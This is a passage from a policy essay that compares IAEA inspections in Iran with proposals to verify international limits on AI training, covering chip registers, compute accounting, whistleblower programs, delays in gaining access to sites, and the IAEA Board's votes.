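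The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise concluded that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. Images can reveal that a statement about a known site is false, though they can't show what the computers in a finished building are calculating. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

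### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to detect secret data centers. Chips should be easier to track than uranium in one respect, because Iran supplied Varamin from its own mine, while a state that wants advanced AI chips depends on a handful of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these plants could register each new chip and follow it to a data center. China's plants would have to admit inspectors too, since Huawei supplies its own AI chips.

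Chips also last only several years, whereas uranium can be stored for decades. If inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, a hidden stock would gradually lose its value.

Accounting for the chips already in use is harder. Epoch AI puts sales through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the number of physical chips is smaller, because one newer chip can equal two or more H100s. If inspectors compiled a world register and got the total wrong by 1 percent, the error would be about 202,000 H100-equivalents, twice the capacity of a 100,000-H100 cluster. About 88,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, each equal to roughly 2.3 H100s, would provide that much capacity. The stock has grown since 2025, so a 1 percent error would now be larger.

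Public estimates are not nearly that accurate. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to specific companies. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is weak because investigators may know who bought a chip without knowing where it is now.

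Inspectors can count chips exactly because they are separate objects, unlike uranium in drums of mixed waste. Errors would come from chips that were never registered or were diverted unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls. Enough chips for a large cluster therefore probably went unaccounted for in that year alone.

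An inspectorate with legal powers could improve on these figures by requiring each data center to list its hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviewed 24 IAEA tools and looked for an AI counterpart to each. It rated hardware lists, the counterpart of the nuclear inventories that states submit, as having low feasibility for now because no international body has the authority to demand them.

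### How many chips a forbidden training run needs

The size of the cluster that inspectors must find depends on the threshold. The time a training run takes is

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization),

where utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice. Take 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100 and a utilization of 40 percent. A thousand H100s then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Ten thousand H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. These are cautious figures, because an H100 can work nearly twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which would roughly halve the time.

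Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four 2025 proposals, by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The last column of the table is calculated with the formula above.

| Proposal | License or monitoring from | Ban above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 |
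| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 |

Satellite images alone could not enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, since a 1 MW site could reach that total in a month. Violations of a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP are at the limit of what Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable, even if the state doesn't try to hide them. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP looks much harder to evade, but a state could still do so by using fewer chips for longer. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the largest that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in just under ten months.

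Miotti and colleagues partly close this gap by also capping a cluster's speed at 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost eight years. The cap helps only if inspectors can find clusters that exceed it, which again means finding sites of about 10 MW. Thresholds are also likely to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

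### What a training run leaves behind

A training run leaves no residue like the uranium particles that survived the demolition at Varamin. It uses electricity and gives off heat while it lasts. Afterwards the same chips can do lawful work, and inspectors could not learn from swipe samples of the building what the chips had computed.

A training run produces a file of numbers, which anyone who has it can copy. The IAEA could ask where ten particular discs of uranium had gone. But if inspectors seized a forbidden model, they could not be sure that they had the only copy, and closing the data center would not undo the training.

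A model's capabilities may be the nearest thing to a lasting trace of a secret training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes among its methods testing a declared developer's models for capability gains that its declared work does not explain. This would help only when inspectors have access to the model. An unexplained gain could come from a secret training run or from a better algorithm, and the test would not show where the work took place.

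### Secret runs on known chips

A state may be able to hide a training run in a known data center. Companies often rent computing from one another under confidential contracts, and Epoch AI says it sometimes cannot tell who is using a data center even after analyzing it thoroughly. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the known chips are being used for.

Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting, as do Scher and Thiergart. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Inspectors verify the entries, subtract the verified work from the total the chips could have performed, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run.

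The accounts would have to be very accurate. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. On the assumptions used above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, just under 1 percent of the total, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes just under 10 percent. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically use only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so inspectors would need proof that chips reported as idle were idle.

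Inspectors could verify the register by repeating a sample of the declared work on a separate cluster and comparing the results. Both sides would have to trust this cluster not to leak the model or its data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Inspectors could also install power meters or devices that record the data passing between chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a training run that a state was trying to disguise.

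A simpler check would limit what the chips can do. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a finished model but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and physical access for inspectors.

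Training spread over several places is harder to control. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could do a large training run together, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Epoch AI says training across several campuses is uncommon, but developers have shown that it works below the largest scale.

Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. The technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices on the network and physical sensors. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Satellite images only supplement these layers. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them, so for now an agreement would have to rely mainly on people.

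### Research on a few chips

People matter even more if an agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, which would otherwise let developers do more with the computing they are allowed. Scher argues that such research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint and it needs relatively few of them. He cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

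The other half needed more, and some ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret project that wanted to overtake the best existing models would probably need a bigger cluster eventually, which would make it easier to find. It would also need skilled staff. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who matter, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

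### Whistleblowers and records

The nuclear archive existed because the AMAD Plan's staff had kept thorough records. AI researchers also benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a secret project would probably produce documents too. Somebody would still have to bring them out, as Israel did in Iran with a raid, but an AI agreement could encourage insiders to come forward.

Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's. The commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs among the measures that states could introduce soonest, but say the programs' effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

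The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each member has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent for a project with 200 members (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and 18 percent for one with 20. A real project would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely, so both figures may be too high. The AMAD Plan was a large organization, yet the IAEA learned of the core documents only after the main effort had ended.

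Published information could supply other leads. Krawec gave her highest feasibility rating to an AI version of the IAEA's open-source database, which gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to check. Independent researchers could build the AI version without any government's consent. She rated voluntary reporting by developers moderately feasible. Both would be most informative about organizations that aren't trying to hide, though a database could also pick up leaks and shipping records.

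Secret projects may also have fewer insiders who could report them. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need fewer people.

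## Would suspicion turn into proof and action in time?

A tip can stop a secret training run only if inspectors and governments act before the run ends. A large run might take about 90 days. The Iranian record shows that getting from a first lead to a response can take much longer.

### How long each step took

| Place | Wait for access | From visit to formal conclusion | 90-day runs that fit into both periods |
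|---|---|---|---|
| Parchin | 43 months after the request | Under 3 months | 15 |
| Turquzabad | 5 months after Israel named it | 75 months | 27 |
| Marivan | About 7 months after the request | About 57 months | 21 |
| Varamin | About 7 months after the request | About 56 months | 21 |

The wait at Turquzabad was the shortest, at five months, but a 90-day run could have started and finished in that time. The IAEA spent most of those months trying to confirm Israel's claim. It reached its conclusion on Parchin quickly because the Road-map set a deadline, but it still could not say whether Iran had tested explosives there.

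The longest delay came before the IAEA had a lead. Iran finished clearing Varamin in May 2004, and inspectors took samples there more than 16 years later. The lead probably came from the nuclear archive, and the IAEA first questioned Iran about a year and a half after Israel seized the archive. The Board moved much faster once it had a finding, declaring Iran in breach 12 days after the IAEA completed its assessment on 31 May 2025.

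These figures probably overstate the time inspectors would need in an AI case. The inspectors in Iran were investigating work that had mostly ended in 2003, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Failure to Comply with IAEA Investigation Raises Concerns* noted in 2020 that nothing suggested it was continuing. Inspectors who suspected a run in progress would have more reason to hurry, but the state would also have more reason to keep them out. The waits for access are therefore a better guide to an AI case than the years of analysis.

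### The access dispute of 2020

In July and August 2019 the IAEA sent Iran three letters with questions about Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan. Iran answered neither the letters nor three reminders, according to the IAEA (2020). On 26 and 27 January 2020 the agency invoked the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying, and asked to take samples at Varamin on 28 January and at Marivan on 30 January. Such short notice is normal under the protocol, which allows visits within 24 hours of a request, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains. Iran refused, and inspectors arrived about seven months later.

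The protocol gave Iran some room to argue, because a state that cannot admit inspectors to an undeclared site must instead make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them nearby or by other means. The IAEA reported that Iran offered no alternative. On 2 June, Iran wrote that it was willing to satisfy the agency but that legal ambiguities remained, and that nobody should call its position on such a "non-urgent issue" a denial of access. The Board passed a resolution that month, and Iran admitted the inspectors in August and September.

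Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA set out the legal case for refusing access in its *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020). It claimed that the Board had closed the matter in 2015, pointed out that the protocol obliges the IAEA to give reasons for a request, and complained that the agency had supplied only copies of papers that Iran considered inauthentic. The IAEA says it gave Iran detailed information, including coordinates. Iran was entitled to reasons, but access would be voluntary if Iran could also decide whether those reasons were good enough.

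Iran also argued that information from spying should have no legal status, and that Israel, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), could not gain rights under Iran's agreements. The point about Israel is weak, because the IAEA made the requests and is a party to the safeguards agreement. A ban on using intelligence would deprive inspectors of their main source of leads. Baker concluded that tips from national agencies appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared facilities.

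Iran's fear of an "endless process" deserves more weight. A hostile state can produce allegations faster than the accused can answer them. By Iran's count, the IAEA carried out 466 inspections in 2019 in states that had accepted the protocol but had not yet received a clean overall assessment, and 432 of them were in Iran. Rivals in an AI agreement could likewise use accusations to disrupt each other's data centers or learn each other's secrets. Inspectors could guard against this by corroborating a tip before acting on it, as the IAEA did with satellite images of Turquzabad. But that corroboration took about four months, longer than the training run.

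### Why the finding took years longer

Iran needed about four months to clear Lavisan-Shian and about five to clear Varamin, so a seven-month wait for access leaves time for a thorough clean-up. Iran was clearing the Marivan site while it kept inspectors out. Uranium particles survived at both sites inspectors sampled in 2020, but an AI developer could delete the records of a training run within hours.

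Iran's changing explanations also caused delays, because the IAEA had to test each one, for example by taking samples at the Bandar Abbas plant. Iran presented its evidence of sabotage only three days before the agency completed its assessment. Iran caused only part of the delay, however. Baker notes that the IAEA often takes a long time to settle questions about undeclared work. For 2021, its evaluations were still open for 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

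The Board was also slow to escalate. Its resolution of 12 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025) followed five others since June 2020. It was the first formal finding in 20 years that Iran was not complying, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

Members were also divided. Russia and China, which both hold vetoes in the UN Security Council, cast the only votes against the June 2024 resolution, as USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) points out. So a majority on the Board could condemn Iran but not promise any consequence. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) described the June 2025 resolution as a warning before a possible referral to the UN. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* and ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026)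 reported similar splits after the strikes.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024: asks Iran to explain uranium traces | 20 | 2 | 12 | USIP |
| June 2025: finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | AFP |
| November 2025: demands full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 | Arms Control Association |
| June 2026: demands a full account of enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | ExchangeMonitor |

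### The strikes and the loss of inspections

Iran answered the June 2025 resolution by announcing a new enrichment site "in a secure location". On the same day it notified the IAEA of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records what happened next. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, after the Board's next resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026,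 and inspections stopped once more.

The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report of 19 November 2026, says there have been no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. But in March 2026 the IAEA saw damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab.

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said the deal required access for inspectors. Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In August Iran demanded an agreed procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks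 IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, the agency inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, whether it held nuclear material or what its design was. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex whose entrances the United States bombed. An IAEA rule requires states to submit design information as soon as they decide to build a plant, but Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. Declaring a site is therefore of limited value if it happens late and nobody can check the declaration.

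The agency has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. That amount contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's 25 kg benchmark for one weapon.

Each side blames the other for the loss of access. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason keeps inspectors from the bombed sites. The day before, Iran had told member states in a statement that the root cause was the attacks and the threat of new ones. It added that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid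 continued military threats* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of the threatened or attacked sites while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026).

The record supports part of each account. The attacks ended inspections in June 2025, and Iran's fear of giving away targets is hard to dismiss while the war goes on. But Iran prolonged the halt with its suspension law and by ending the Cairo agreement. Inspectors had also lost their right to visit undeclared places more than four years before the first strikes, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

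### What AI researchers take from the nuclear record

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the June 2025 strikes on Iran. He favors such a body, which would inspect the largest data centers and establish facts that all sides could trust, and he thinks chips are much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. But he observed that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and war still followed. Iran did dispute them, but better evidence about its old sites would probably not have prevented the strikes. An inspectorate can't decide how others should respond when a state breaks the rules.

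Brundage also warns that inspectors may miss the detail that matters most. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, a decision that is harder to verify than large-scale enrichment. In his AI example, a company secretly disables a safety feature because it slows down automated research.

The JCPOA was designed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb if it decided to build one. Brundage thinks the equivalent breakout time for AI could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific change, but that the most dangerous activities may take months. The shortest times are plausible for changes to an existing model. Training a new one takes longer, so inspectors would have some chance to intervene, but far less time than the JCPOA gave them.

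Baker finds the historical record more reassuring. Safeguards agreements without the Additional Protocol repeatedly missed secret facilities, including those of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Yet in every case, others discovered the weapons program or the state abandoned it before it produced a bomb. Baker knows of no major failure where the protocol applied, but calls it nearly untested against secret weapons work. He counts its detection of undeclared work in Iran as a success, though he notes that the length of the delay in detecting it was unclear. But inspectors using the protocol in Iran uncovered an old program, which does not show that they could catch one in progress.

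Baker's reassuring conclusion depends on bomb programs being slow. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders are equally likely to discover a secret project on any given day and take five years on average. The chance that they discover it before it finishes is 1 − e^(−T/5), where T is its length in years. That chance is 86 percent for a ten-year weapons program and 5 percent for a 90-day training run. Raising the chance to 86 percent for the training run would require cutting the average time to discovery to 45 days, and governments would still need time to respond.

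A state that must first build a hidden data center is easier to catch, because buying chips and putting up buildings gives outsiders more time to notice. If it already has the chips, outsiders can only catch it during the training run. Another reason for confidence about nuclear weapons, according to Baker, is that states usually want others to know they have a bomb, for deterrence and prestige. A state with a forbidden AI model could use it in secret.

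### What the proposed remedies would fix

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. This would prevent a wait for access like the 43 months at Parchin where chips were known, but it would not help with chips that a state had hidden.

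To find hidden chips, the draft relies partly on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected undeclared sites. They would help in a case like Parchin if inspectors knew which building to visit. But the IAEA already had a similar right of access in 2020, and Iran still delayed access for seven months.

A treaty can add delay by requiring a vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, at least 30 of 51 council members would have to approve an inspection. The same proportion of the IAEA's Board would be 21 members. Of the four resolutions in the table, only the June 2026 one won that many votes.

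Baker explains that the IAEA can report a state merely because it cannot verify compliance, but in practice it tends to wait for clearer evidence of a serious violation. An AI agreement could instead treat a refusal of access lasting more than a few days as a violation, so inspectors would not need to prove what was inside the building. Under that rule, the Board could have found Iran in breach in February 2020, more than five years earlier than it did. The rule would also penalize a state that refused a malicious request, so the agreement would need a fast way to reject bad tips.

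National intelligence helps in the years when inspectors have no lead, and the draft supports independent verification by the United States and China. Each country would still distrust the other's evidence, as Iran distrusts Israel's. Baker suggests that inspectors are useful even when a spy agency already knows about a site, because other governments are more likely to believe them. Inspectors have to get inside the site to earn that trust.

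Whistleblowers could report an AI training run while it is in progress, whereas the nuclear archive came to light more than 14 years after Iran halted the AMAD Plan. The United States offers up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, and Iran cites this offer to defend its refusal to admit inspectors. A state would find it harder to dismiss a whistleblower scheme as espionage if the inspectorate ran it and protected the informants.

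The NPT sets no penalties for violations. Scher and Abecassis's draft provides for diplomacy and sanctions first, and members could then escalate to other means of disrupting a forbidden project. Agreeing on responses in advance would address the Board's inability to attach consequences to its findings, but someone would still have to decide that a violation had occurred. The draft's Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, and either country could block a finding against itself unless an accused member lost its vote.

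Military force might stop a training run, but inspectors could lose their access as a result, as they did in Iran. They would then have less chance of finding any copies of the model held elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state which keeps its chips could break out quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others far more time to respond. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely instead on strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules. The Board's votes on Iran are a reason to doubt that governments would have that will.
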